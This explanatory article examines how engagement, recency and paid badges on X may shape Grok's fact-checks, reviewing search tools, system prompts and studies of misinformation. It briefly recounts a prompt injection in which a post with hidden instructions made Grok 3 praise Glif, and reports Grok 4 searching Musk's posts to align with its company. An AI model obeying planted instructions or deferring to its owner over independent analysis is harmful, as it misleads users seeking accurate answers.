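This pattern could arise because X gives more reach to accounts on more expensive plans, or because the accounts with the biggest audiences buy those plans, even if X gives subscribers no boost. A business that depends on its posts for income has a good reason to pay $40 a month, and it probably also has more followers, posts more video and knows when its audience is online. Buffer says that follower numbers alone don't explain the difference, but it infers this from the size of the gap and doesn't report a comparison of accounts with similar followings. The accounts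 in its data may also be unusual, since most people on X don't use scheduling software.

A stronger study would follow the same accounts before and after they subscribed, alongside similar accounts that never did. Even then, people might subscribe just when they were starting to post more seriously. To rule this out, researchers could recruit a few thousand willing users, give Premium to a random half through X's gift subscriptions, and compare how many views the two groups' posts received. The same experiment could test whether a subscription moves posts up in search, which is more relevant to Grok.

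Data for the first kind of study may become easier to get. Under the plan that the European Commission accepted in July 2026, X must give eligible researchers free access to public data and change its terms to let them scrape it. X has six months to do this, and an independent audit will follow.

Buffer's figures also suggest that the boost, if it is real, matters for some claims and hardly at all for others. The median engagement rate was 0.49% for Premium accounts and 0.53% for Premium+. Multiplying those rates by each tier's median views gives a rough estimate of three interactions per post for Premium and eight for Premium+, far fewer than the 40,000 likes of a viral rumour. After a major attack, an ordinary subscriber's post would still be far from the top of the results on engagement alone. For a claim about a small town's water supply, with perhaps 30 posts mentioning it, eight interactions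 could be enough to put a post first.

Those are typical posts, unlike the ones that reach the top of a busy search. We can't tell from medians whether a large account whose posts already get 400,000 views would gain far more from a boost than the median subscriber does, or nothing because its followers would have seen the post anyway.

### Paying creators and limiting who can ask

Premium subscribers can also apply for a share of X's revenue, according to X, which makes a subscription a possible source of income. If the payments rise with engagement from other subscribers, creators have a reason to post whatever those people will react to. A dramatic claim about a closed airport could then earn more than a dull, accurate one, and the same reactions would also raise the post in Top. X forbids buying followers and trading likes, and it excludes posts that break its content policies from monetization,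 but neither restriction would stop an honest mistake or an exaggeration that people enjoy sharing.

When demand is high, Grok now replies only to Premium subscribers, according to Wack and Warren. This limit did not exist in January and February 2026, when users made the requests in Wack and Warren's sample, so the figures may not describe what happens at busy times today.

Demand is probably high during breaking news, and the limit would then leave Grok checking only the posts that subscribers question. If subscribers tend to doubt different posts from everyone else, some rumours that non-subscribers doubt would get no public verdict. The limit should not change the verdict on any one post, unless X tailors Grok's search results to the person who asks.

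## What Grok searches for and what it sees

X's ranking can affect a verdict only if Grok runs a search that uses it. For the airport claim, Grok might search X in Top or Latest order, read the replies under the questioned post, or search the web instead of X.

In conversations with users, the Grok chatbot often cites X. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, includes 14,415 with Grok, and 57% of them contain sources. X accounts for 40,624 of the references, more than three times as many as Wikipedia, though some may be to posts that users were asking about. These figures don't carry over directly to public fact-checks, for which Mantzarlis reported that the bot still relies on mainstream sources.

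### The four search functions

The four functions in xAI's manual let different signals into the evidence:

| Function | What comes back | Signal it lets in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search, Top | Posts that match the query, highest Top score first | Engagement, with the other parts of the Top score |
| Keyword search, Latest | Posts that match the query, newest first | Recency |
| Semantic search | Posts close in meaning to the query | Similarity to the query, and possibly others |
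| User search | Profiles that match a name or description | Unknown, though it might favour well-known accounts |
| Thread fetch | One post with its parent posts and replies | The views of whoever replied |

The model can combine these calls. It might find a post by the local reporter, look up his profile, and then fetch the thread where he describes the terminal. According to xAI, developers can limit the number of rounds, and the response lists each call by name. Public replies from @grok don't include this list.

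When Grok fetches a thread, it also gets posts that its keyword searches didn't find. The replies to a rumour that an airport has closed may include jokes, people repeating the rumour, and a passenger who is sitting in the airport. Developers can restrict keyword and semantic searches to certain accounts or dates, but these limits don't apply to thread fetches.

xAI also counts quoted posts among the posts fetched, so the model presumably receives them. If five people quote the rumour to debunk it, the model might read the rumour five times, each time next to a denial. It is hard to guess whether that would make the rumour more or less convincing.

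By default, the developer version doesn't look at images or videos in the posts it finds. If a claim rests on a fake video of a burning terminal, a model with this setting has to rely on what people write about the video.

### Grok's description of its own search tool

xAI's manual doesn't give the default order or the default number of posts. In July 2025 Simon Willison asked Grok for the full instructions for its search tool and posted the answer on GitHub, a site for sharing code, under his username, simonw (2025). Grok reported these settings:

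| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Order of keyword results | Top, unless the model chooses Latest |
| Posts per keyword or semantic search | 10, unless the model asks for a different number |
| Profiles per user search | 3 |
| Minimum relevance score in semantic search | 0.18 |
| Example of a keyword query | `(puppy OR kitten) (sweet OR cute) filter:images min_faves:10` |

This is the model's own account, and it is more than a year old. Chatbots can make up text about their own instructions. When Grok described a change to its prompt in May 2025, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust chatbots on this, "Grok in particular". But a longer description of Grok 4's tools that pre63 posted on GitHub contains the same defaults and the same puppy query. A model would be unlikely to invent the same settings twice, so this account was probably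 accurate for the chatbot at the time, unless one was copied from the other.

If the default was Top, engagement affects any keyword search in which the model doesn't select Latest. The ranking also matters more for the model than for a person, because a person can scroll through all 50 ranked posts that X's search returns, while the model would receive only the first ten.

The last part of the example query, `min_faves:10`, removes posts with fewer than ten likes, whereas Top only ranks less popular posts lower. By Buffer's figures, even the typical Premium+ post would probably be removed. The example is about puppies, and Grok doesn't have to copy it when it checks a claim, but language models often imitate the examples in their instructions.

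Grok also listed operators for reposts and replies, and one that can exclude posts above a given number of reposts, which would let Grok search for less popular posts. None of the listed operators selects posts by blue check. Grok introduced the list with "including", though, so others may work.

Popularity matters much less when few posts match a search. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted a nonsense word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap", with an instruction written in decorative characters. Willison reported in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that anyone who then typed the word to Grok 3 got a haiku praising Glif. Almost nobody else had used the word, so hardly any other posts matched, however many likes Stelzer's had. The same could happen with a claim about a small airport that only four people have mentioned.

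### Why semantic search may avoid the engagement ranking

Semantic search usually converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the query in the same way and scores each post by how close its list is to the query's. Identically worded posts get the same score, whether they have 4 likes or 40,000. In Grok's description, the search removes posts that score below 0.18.

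But 3,000 posts might clear that threshold, and xAI doesn't document how the tool chooses and orders ten of them. The obvious rule is to take the ten closest matches. But the tool could also use popularity, either by reordering the matches by engagement or by searching an index that contains only posts with at least a certain number of views.

Semantic search has its own weakness with duplicate posts. If 500 accounts paste the same sentence about an explosion, all 500 copies get the same score, and ten of them could fill the results.

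### Two searches for one rumour

Suppose the rumour is about the airport in Northport, an invented city, and X contains six posts on it:

| Post | Age | Likes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. "Northport airport closed after explosion" | 50 min | 40,000 |
| B. "Northport airport closed and the media won't report it" | 35 min | 9,000 |
| C. "Northport airport shut? I fly in two hours" | 20 min | 150 |
| D. "At Northport airport, departures running normally" (local reporter) | 12 min | 40 |
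| E. "Northport airport is open" (the airport) | 8 min | 85 |
| F. "Northport airport closed, tell everyone" | 2 min | 0 |

The model could reasonably write either of these queries:

1. `"Northport airport" (closed OR shut) min_faves:100`, in Top order
2. `"Northport airport" (closed OR open OR departures) within_time:30m`, in Latest order

If X ranks posts by engagement, the first search returns A, B and C: two posts that affirm the closure and one from a worried passenger. The second returns three different posts, F, E and D. One affirms the closure, and the other two are from people in a position to know, who deny it.

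The likes filter is only partly responsible. Without it, the first search would gain only F, because the reporter and the airport used neither "closed" nor "shut". People who correct a rumour often describe what is happening instead of repeating the claim, so a query built from the claim's own words can miss them. If the model added "open" and "departures" to the first query, it would still have to change the filter to find D and E, which both have fewer than 100 likes.

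The filter does usefully remove F, which looks like spam. A model that ran both searches would receive all six posts and could compare the accounts of the two best-placed witnesses, which agree.

### What arrives with each post

Like counts and badges can have a cue effect only if they reach the model. Micah Lee, a software engineer, asked Grok about this in February 2025 and published the conversation in *Grok will share detailed responses from X's API*. According to Grok's replies, it receives the text of each post, the time it was posted, and counts of likes and reposts. Grok also printed a profile of Musk in the format X uses to send data to other programs, which included 208.3 million followers and "verified": true.

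Lee took this as real data from X, but Grok may have made much of it up. Its replies described some of the counts as its own approximations. It also gave an ID for Musk's latest post, which it dated to about two hours before the conversation on 25 February 2025. X builds the time of posting into each ID, and dividing the ID by 2²² gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. The ID Grok gave works out to 1 September 2024, so it can't belong to that post. The conversation shows that Grok can produce text in the format of X's data, but it is weak evidence that the model receives such data with each post.

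| Data | Evidence | Does it reach the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | xAI documents that the model reads the posts it fetches | Yes |
| Time of posting | Grok gave Lee a time, and xAI's prompt for Grok 4 asks for searches "over chronological events" | Probably |
| Likes and reposts | Grok's own claim | Possibly |
| Views | Grok listed a view count only for attached media | No good evidence for posts |
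| Followers | Grok printed a count, which it said was approximate | Possibly, perhaps through user search |
| Badge | Grok printed a "verified" field | Possibly |

The model's search filters can also indicate popularity and age, so hiding the counts and dates in the results would not remove every cue. If the model searches for posts with at least 100 likes, every result has at least that many, even if the results contain no counts. Likewise, a search for posts from the last 30 minutes returns only posts that recent.

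The badge is ambiguous even if the model receives it, because a field that only reads "verified": true wouldn't distinguish a paying subscriber from an organisation that X has checked. Much of what people have written about the badge also dates from before 2023.

### What xAI tells Grok about sources

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives a model before the user's message. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after the bot brought up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated posts, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), published on a developer site, reproduces that month's release, including a prompt for @grok.

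In the May version, one step analyzed the post, and a second step used that analysis and the user's question to write a reply of up to 750 characters. In the prompt for the second step, xAI told the model that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". xAI also told it to treat the results as "a first-pass internet search" and to express uncertainty when unsure.

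The reply-writing prompt doesn't mention likes, followers, badges or recency. It also has no slot for the retrieved posts, so the model that wrote the reply would have seen a like count only if the analysis included it. Any effect of these cues probably arose in the first step. A short summary written before the reply-writing step could also turn "three accounts claim" into "reports confirm".

xAI ranked sources in other prompts in the same release. For the button that explains a post, it told Grok to prioritise peer-reviewed research. For a research mode called DeepSearch, it named its financial data feeds as the most reliable source of prices. It also told the chatbot not to trust posts or web pages claiming that Grok 3.5 was available. But the May prompts contain no instruction to trust popular or verified accounts, or to ignore popularity and badges, so the model is left with whatever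 associations it learned in training.

xAI then changed its instructions on sources several times in July 2025. Early that month it told Grok to look for diverse sources "representing all parties" when a question concerned current events, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the May wording, which had only warned Grok against deferring to the media automatically. On 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt, according to The Decoder.

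These instructions target news outlets. If xAI tells the model to give less weight to news reports and doesn't mention X posts, those posts, including popular ones, may gain influence by comparison. One copy of the Grok 4 prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), partly corrects this by telling the model to treat subjective viewpoints from "media and X users" as biased. But "airport closed" is a factual claim, so it isn't clear that the model would apply this instruction to it.

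The instruction to find diverse sources could counteract the ranking more directly, because the model has to write more than one query to look for each side of a dispute. *Don't Change My View* (2025) includes a copy of the Grok 4 prompt, which tells the model to find sources that represent all parties, but only for controversial questions. The model might not treat a rumour about an airport as controversial until somebody has denied it.

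The published prompts are also incomplete. After @grok echoed extremist posts in July 2025, its account blamed several instructions, and Willison noted that at least one of them had never appeared in the published files. One of the blamed instructions told the bot to reflect the tone and context of the post, so even an instruction that doesn't mention evidence can change how much other people's posts influence Grok.

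On its GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, the company describes the collection of prompts as covering both the chatbot and @grok. In September 2026 the page still gave the date of the last update as 18 November 2025. xAI has released new models since then, so it has probably stopped publishing changes to the prompts rather than left them unchanged for ten months.

### When Grok searched for Musk's posts

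In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for `from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)`. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

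Grok's behaviour varied. Another user saw it look for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran three web searches and two X searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder reported that Grok searched for Musk's views on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but did not search for his views when asked about the best type of mango.

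A `from:elonmusk` search selects posts by author instead of popularity. It excludes every other account, so likes can affect only which of Musk's posts come back. Grok put this restriction in its own query, so X's ranking didn't cause it, and changing the ranking wouldn't have fixed it.

Willison found nothing in the prompt that told Grok to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok did so when asked for an opinion because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the prompt to require analysis independent of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

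Those users were mostly asking for opinions, and there is less reason for the model to search for its owner's posts when the question is whether an airport is open. The episode matters more for how people discovered it, which was by seeing `from:elonmusk` in the searches the chatbot displayed. If @grok ran a similar search before replying publicly, readers would see the verdict but not the search.

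### What xAI has not disclosed

xAI has not said whether @grok uses the same search tool as the one it sells to developers. The bot has to answer a great many people within seconds, so xAI might give it fewer searches or a simpler set of functions. By contrast, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, released the prompts and code of an AI system that searched the web and X and wrote 1,614 Community Notes. Outsiders can check how that system gathers its evidence, which they can't do for @grok.

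It is also unclear whether Grok's Top search uses the same ranking as the search box on X. Both use the same names for their sort orders, and the description of Grok's search tool lists X's search operators, so xAI probably sends the queries to X's search system. Nikita Bier has said that AI agents had been overloading that system, which also suggests that automated searches run through it, though he may not have meant Grok's. The tool could still filter or reorder the results before the model receives them.

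If the ranking is the same, somebody's location, interests and network may affect the results. X might treat Grok as a user with no history, in which case everyone who asks about Northport gets results from the same ranking. It might instead use the @grok account's profile, or personalise the search for the person who asked. According to Willison, Grok's system prompt in December 2024 began with the user's name, handle and location, so the software around the chatbot had some of the information needed to personalise the search for that user.

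Personalising search results for the person who asks would be the most troubling for a fact-check. Someone who follows many accounts that spread the rumour could get those accounts' posts as evidence, while a sceptic who asks the same question gets the reporter's posts. Grok could then give them different verdicts because of whom they follow. Developers who test Grok through xAI's tool might never see this difference, because their searches need not involve an X account.

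## Whether popularity, recency and payment predict accuracy

Grok could be right to give popular posts more weight. A fact-checker who knew only a post's like count should give it some weight if accurate and inaccurate posts tend to get different numbers of likes, and none if the numbers are about the same. The same goes for a post's age and its author's blue check.

### How much a signal should count

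The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a signal provides:

Likelihood ratio = P(signal | accurate) / P(signal | inaccurate)

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of accurate posts that have the signal divided by the share of inaccurate posts that have it. Multiplying the odds that a post is accurate by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the signal.

Suppose 30% of accurate posts about the airport come from accounts with a blue check, and so do 28% of inaccurate ones. The ratio is 1.07, so a reader who was 50% confident in a post should move to 52% on seeing the badge. Now suppose 2% of accurate posts and 8% of inaccurate ones have more than 10,000 likes. The ratio is 0.25, so the same reader should drop to 20% on seeing the like count. Likes would then be good evidence about accuracy, but a model that gave popular posts more weight would favor the ones more likely to be inaccurate.

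The ratio also determines how large the implicit credibility weight should be. In an earlier example, a post denying the airport story went from 40 likes to 40,000, and Grok's "true" answers fell from 60 in 100 to 50. If those shares reflect the model's confidence, the odds that the story is true fell by a factor of 1.5, from 60:40 to 50:50. That drop would be justified if having 40,000 likes instead of 40 multiplied the odds that a post is accurate by 1.5.

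Grok can also read the post itself, which may make a signal redundant. If paid accounts were more accurate only because they linked to official notices more often, the badge would add no information once the model had seen the link. Ideally, the ratio would compare posts whose text is equally credible. Research on likes and badges rarely does this, so its figures are only a rough guide to how much weight a model should give those signals.

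### Do popular posts tend to be true?

Two well-known studies of Twitter seem to give opposite answers. For *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011), Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete collected over 2,500 topics that users suddenly started posting about during two months of 2010. A classifier identified 747 as news. Seven paid online workers judged each of these from a sample of ten tweets, and at least five had to agree on a label. They marked 306 topics as almost certainly true and 302 as likely or almost certainly false. The researchers left out the other 139, which were unclear.

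The researchers trained a program to predict these labels, and it got 86% of them right. Topics with many retweets were more likely to be credible. A version that used only six measures of how a topic had spread classed 60.6% of the believed topics and 9.1% of the doubted ones as credible. That is a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, so a credible classification would raise a reader's estimate that a topic was one of the believed ones from 50% to 87%.

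But the labels record what the workers believed, and nobody checked whether the stories were true. The workers also judged the topics from the tweets themselves, some of which were marked "RT" for retweet. Those marks may have made widely shared stories look more believable, which would make retweets seem to predict accuracy better than they do.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The organisations agreed with one another on 95 to 98% of the verdicts. The data covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, each consisting of an original tweet and all its retweets, and involved about 3 million people.

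False news spread further and faster than true news. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached 1,000 to 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after controlling for the author's follower count, activity, account age and verification status. False stories were also more novel, which may be why people shared them.

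Because fact-checkers might pick false claims that have already gone viral, the researchers had three students check 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical.

### How both studies can be right

Castillo and colleagues measured the spread of whole topics, while Vosoughi and colleagues measured individual cascades. Suppose an airport closes and 2,000 people post about it independently, getting five retweets each, or 10,000 in all. A false report of a closure might come from three posts with 3,000 retweets each, or 9,000 in all. The true story has more retweets overall, but each false post has 600 times as many as each true one.

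The data from Vosoughi and colleagues fit this pattern, because true rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. The older study fits it less well, because Castillo and colleagues found that credible news tended to start with one or a few users. The pattern therefore can't fully explain why the two studies disagree.

The kind of story probably matters more. Trending news in 2010 included floods and patent lawsuits, which few people would dispute, while fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that somebody doubts. Popularity might be a good sign of accuracy across all news, because big true events get a lot of attention, but a bad sign among disputed claims. The 2018 study is closer to Grok's situation, because Grok's users mostly ask about claims they doubt and Top ranks individual posts.

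Its data end in 2017, though. The most relevant recent figures for X come from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), a study of six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. In October 2025, accounts on X that repeatedly posted misinformation got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar numbers of followers. In the first measurement, from that spring, the ratio was about four.

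This agrees with the 2018 result, but a tenfold gap in engagement is not a likelihood ratio of one tenth. Unreliable accounts also post things that are true, and if the figure is an average, a few huge posts could produce it. Suppose credible accounts get 100 likes on every post, while an unreliable account gets 100 likes on 99 posts and 90,100 on one, for an average of 1,000. A reader could then infer almost nothing from a count of 100 likes, but a count of 90,100 would be strong evidence that the account was unreliable. Top tends to pick out posts with very high counts.

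However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two studies of X in which posts that Community Notes identified as misleading got fewer reposts, quotes and replies than posts that were not misleading. The studies presumably compared only posts that someone had written a note about. People may defend an accurate post in a note only when it is already very popular, which would inflate the engagement figures for accurate posts.

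Comparisons among false posts can't show whether popularity predicts accuracy, because they don't measure how many likes accurate posts get. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), AI-generated misleading posts got 48% more likes than other misleading posts, and the more believable posts got fewer likes than the least believable ones. So likes don't seem to track how plausible a false post is. Overall, a very high like count is probably weak evidence against a disputed post, and treating it as evidence in the post's favour would be hard to defend.

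### A thousand likes are not a thousand judgments

If 1,000 people checked a claim independently and most of them were right more often than not, their majority verdict would be reliable. Likes are less reliable, partly because people also like jokes, insults and their friends' posts, and because early likes influence later ones.

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether earlier votes affect later ones on a social news site where users vote on comments. According to *Meta*, a forum post about the experiment, the researchers up-voted randomly chosen new comments and compared them with a control group. *Social influence bias* found that the fake up-votes made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, their quality can't explain the difference. Fake down-votes had no such lasting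 effect because other users corrected them.

The effect varied with the topic and with whether people were rating friends or enemies, so it may be larger or smaller on X. Quality also has some influence on popularity. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* quotes the results of a music market experiment in which the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

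Herding can reduce how much information each like adds. By a standard formula, if the correlation between any two likes is ρ, then n likes carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 likes carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and so do 40,000 likes. Nobody has measured ρ for accuracy on X, but even a small correlation greatly limits what a large count can show.

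Treating retweets as independent evidence can also make popular posts look far too suspicious. If a falsehood is 70% more likely than a truth to get a retweet, one retweet has a likelihood ratio of 1/1.7, or 0.59, for truth over falsehood. Multiplying the ratios for ten retweets gives 0.005, which would make almost any post with ten retweets look false. This calculation is wrong because the ten people did not decide independently.

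Coordinated reposting makes engagement counts an even weaker sign of accuracy. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two groups of about 20 accounts each that posted about the Iran war. In the first group, 82% of members' reposts were of each other's posts, and in the second, 91%. But nearly all the engagement came from outside the groups. In the second group, "Times of Iran News" got nearly 300 reposts from other members, 35% of all the reposts the group made. That implies the group made about 860 reposts, while its posts received 410,000. Members' reposts may have given the posts an early push, as the fake up-votes did, though ISD attributes the reach to X's For You feed and reposts by prominent accounts.

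The content of responses to a post might be a better signal of its accuracy than the number of responses. Castillo and colleagues reported from their earlier work that, after the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Twitter users questioned false information much more than information that proved true. X's published Top formula does not account for the content of responses.

### When newer is better

A newer post is better evidence than an older one when the facts have changed. Suppose officials report 12 deaths at 10 a.m. and 31 at 6 p.m. By 7 p.m., a morning post that gives the toll as 12 is out of date, although it was accurate when it was posted. If 80% of the posts with the right toll are less than an hour old, compared with 20% of those with the wrong one, being less than an hour old has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the post being right.

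In the first hour after the accident, every post about it is less than an hour old, whether right or wrong, so the ratio is exactly 1. The newest posts may also be unusually unreliable, because people want answers before anyone has them. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes false content filling this gap early in a conflict. Sorting by date doesn't help, because all the available posts were written before the facts were known.

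Recency becomes useful once corrections start to arrive, and some arrive early as replies. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), about 16% to 19% of comments on misleading posts were fact-checks, even before anyone had created a note. A model that fetches the thread could find these corrections early, but it would still have to distinguish them from mistaken objections.

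A false post may spread most before a correction appears. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes reduced reposts more when they appeared soon after the post. A late correction will therefore often be newer and less popular than the claim it corrects, so Latest is more likely than Top to return it.

A new post can contain old footage, so the date of a post doesn't show when its video was filmed. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes a viral clip that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh but was of an earlier, unrelated car accident in the city. A search that favours new posts would treat the clip as fresh evidence, although the model would need the filming date to assess it.

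Checking the age of footage may also become less useful. Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, counted 169 false claims about the war by 13 November and found a shift from misrepresented photos and videos to AI fabrications. A search for older copies of a newly generated video will find nothing.

### Counting false posts from paid accounts

The most quoted figure about paid verification comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Brewster, Howard and Schimmel (2023), in *'Verified' Users on X Account for 73 Percent of the Most Viral*, took ten false or unsubstantiated claims from the first week of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023 and found the 25 posts with the most engagement for each. Verified accounts published 186 of those 250 posts (74%), including 24 of the 25 for the claim that Ukraine had sold weapons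 to Hamas. The true figures could be higher, because subscribers were able to hide their checkmarks.

The pattern was similar when the US and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Almost all the most viral posts WIRED reviewed on one Saturday came from accounts with blue checks, according to Briefly's *X Is Drowning in Disinformation Following US and Israel's Attack on Iran*.

Neither count shows that a badge makes a post less likely to be accurate. They give the share of viral false posts that came from paid accounts, which is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. The top half, the share of viral accurate posts that came from paid accounts, is missing. Depending on that share, NewsGuard's figure is compatible with opposite conclusions:

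| Assumed share of accurate viral posts with a check | Ratio for a post with a check | Ratio for a post without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| 74.4%, as among the false posts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.21 | 0.39 |

Paid accounts reach more people, so they will be over-represented among viral posts of every kind, including true ones. The gap between the 74% and the share of all accounts that pay, about 27% in Buffer's data, therefore doesn't by itself show that paid accounts are less accurate. X may also add to their reach. After NewsGuard published its count, X told it that Premium posts get a boost in search results and replies, according to an editor's note on the article. This is firmer evidence of priority in search than Musk's promise, at least for 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) also found that the home feed's code includes each author's paid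 status in the data it attaches to posts.

*Request a Note* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It studied posts that users had asked Community Notes writers to check, some of which were presumably true. Blue-check accounts wrote 72.5% of these posts, unverified accounts wrote 13.8%, and governments and businesses wrote the rest. The blue-check share is close to NewsGuard's 74%, as one would expect if the badge were a weak indicator of accuracy. But the posts come from a different period and cover different topics, and someone had found each of them suspicious, so comparing the two shares doesn't give a reliable ratio.

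Even before X sold badges, they were common among accounts that spread falsehoods. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) found that 39.4% of the accounts in its sample of misinformation about the war in Ukraine already had the old check. These included a Ukrainian newspaper and the UK Ministry of Defence. The posts people notice tend to come from prominent accounts, so some of NewsGuard's 74% may reflect prominence instead of payment.

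Even the old, unpaid verification check may have been a weak predictor of accuracy. Vosoughi and colleagues found that users who spread false news were verified less often than those who spread true news, but the gap was only 0.4 percentage points. How much that matters depends on how rare the check was. If the rates were 10% and 9.6%, users who spread true news were 1.04 times as likely to be verified. If they were 1% and 0.6%, those users were 1.67 times as likely.

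Researchers could fairly easily find out how often accurate posts carry today's paid badge, for comparison with false ones. For NewsGuard's claims, they could have collected 250 equally viral accurate posts about the same war and counted how many came from accounts with the badge. With samples of that size, a gap between 60% and 74% would be unlikely to arise by chance. They could also use Science Feedback's sample, for which fact-checkers judged 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be included. About 11% of the exposure-weighted posts on X were false or misleading, or roughly 220 of 2,000. Recording which authors had paid would show how common the badge was among both misleading and accurate posts.

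### Does the fee keep unreliable accounts out?

The best argument for the paid checkmark is that it makes fake accounts expensive. X said it had blocked 800 million accounts in a year for manipulation, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*. At $8 a month each, checkmarks for all of them would cost $6.4 billion a month. Almost nobody running fake accounts on that scale could afford this, so a checkmark is probably decent evidence that an account isn't part of a huge bot farm.

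Small networks can easily afford Premium. All 18 accounts in the second group that ISD studied had it, and 82% of them got the check in February or March 2026. At $8 each, the subscriptions would cost $144 a month. The group's posts got more than 370 million views in the first month of the war, so the subscriptions would cost about 39 cents per million views. X removed many of the accounts in both groups, but only after their posts had spread.

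Payment details should also make it easier to find out who runs an account. That may help X or the police, but neither Grok nor a reader can see anyone's card number. X doesn't seem to have used the information consistently either. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported more than two dozen Premium accounts belonging to Iranian officials and state-controlled news outlets, potentially in breach of US sanctions, according to Channels TV. X then removed the checkmarks from some of them. The account holders weren't hidden, so X hardly needed payment records to identify them.

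Showing the public where accounts are based may do more than paid verification to curb misleading accounts. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) states this effect in its title. One of its breakdowns includes 1,346 accounts with a blue check and 3,591 without, which suggests that accounts with a check can also mislead people about their location.

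A badge could also make a false post look less disputed than it is. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* found that fact-checks made up 16.28% of comments on misleading posts by verified authors, against 19.41% for unverified authors. Readers might trust the badge, or verified authors might attract more comments of other kinds. In a fuller statistical model, verification had no significant effect on the number of fact-checking comments, so the lower share is weak evidence that the badge discourages fact-checking.

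Even a fee that kept out every bot might not make the remaining posts much more accurate. When Vosoughi and colleagues removed bots from their data, false news still spread further and faster than true news, because people were spreading it. But those bots predate the language models that can now write convincing posts in bulk, so keeping bots out may improve accuracy more today than it would have then.

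## How to test whether these signals change a verdict

If likes, dates and badges are weak evidence about a disputed post, they should hardly change Grok's verdict. To test this, an auditor can give Grok the same posts twice, changing only one signal, and compare the answers. Researchers have run similar experiments on other language models, and the results give some idea of what to expect from Grok and which mistakes could spoil the test.

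### Follower counts and other signs of popularity

Early work suggested that models responded mainly to relevance. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each model was given a question and two web passages with opposite answers, in both orders. The models' answers matched a passage substantially more often if it began with a line stating that it was about the question. Adding scientific references made little difference or made a match less likely. But the passages were shown without dates or web addresses, so the results can't show how the models would have reacted to a source.

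In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the source of a claim affects 13 models that anyone can download. Each model received two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, about a person, building or event invented so that the model couldn't rely on its training. When the tables came from two social media accounts, one with fewer than 100 followers and the other with at least 1,000, the models leaned toward the account with more followers. They also leaned toward newspapers with a higher circulation. That preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just favouring bigger numbers.

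The models also favoured government sources and newspapers over individuals, but repetition could reverse this. When two social media accounts gave the same table separately, support for their answer rose by an average of 34 percentage points, enough to outweigh a government source. It rose by 30 points when the same account's table appeared twice, and by only 6 when a single table named both accounts. The models apparently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. On X, where many accounts paste the same sentence, repetition could matter more than any number of likes.

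*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent effect of follower counts. The study gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different sources, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to prefer fewer followers when asked about the sources themselves, but more when choosing between stories. Some of the disagreement with Schuster and colleagues may arise because choosing the better-reported story is a different task from deciding which of two facts is right.

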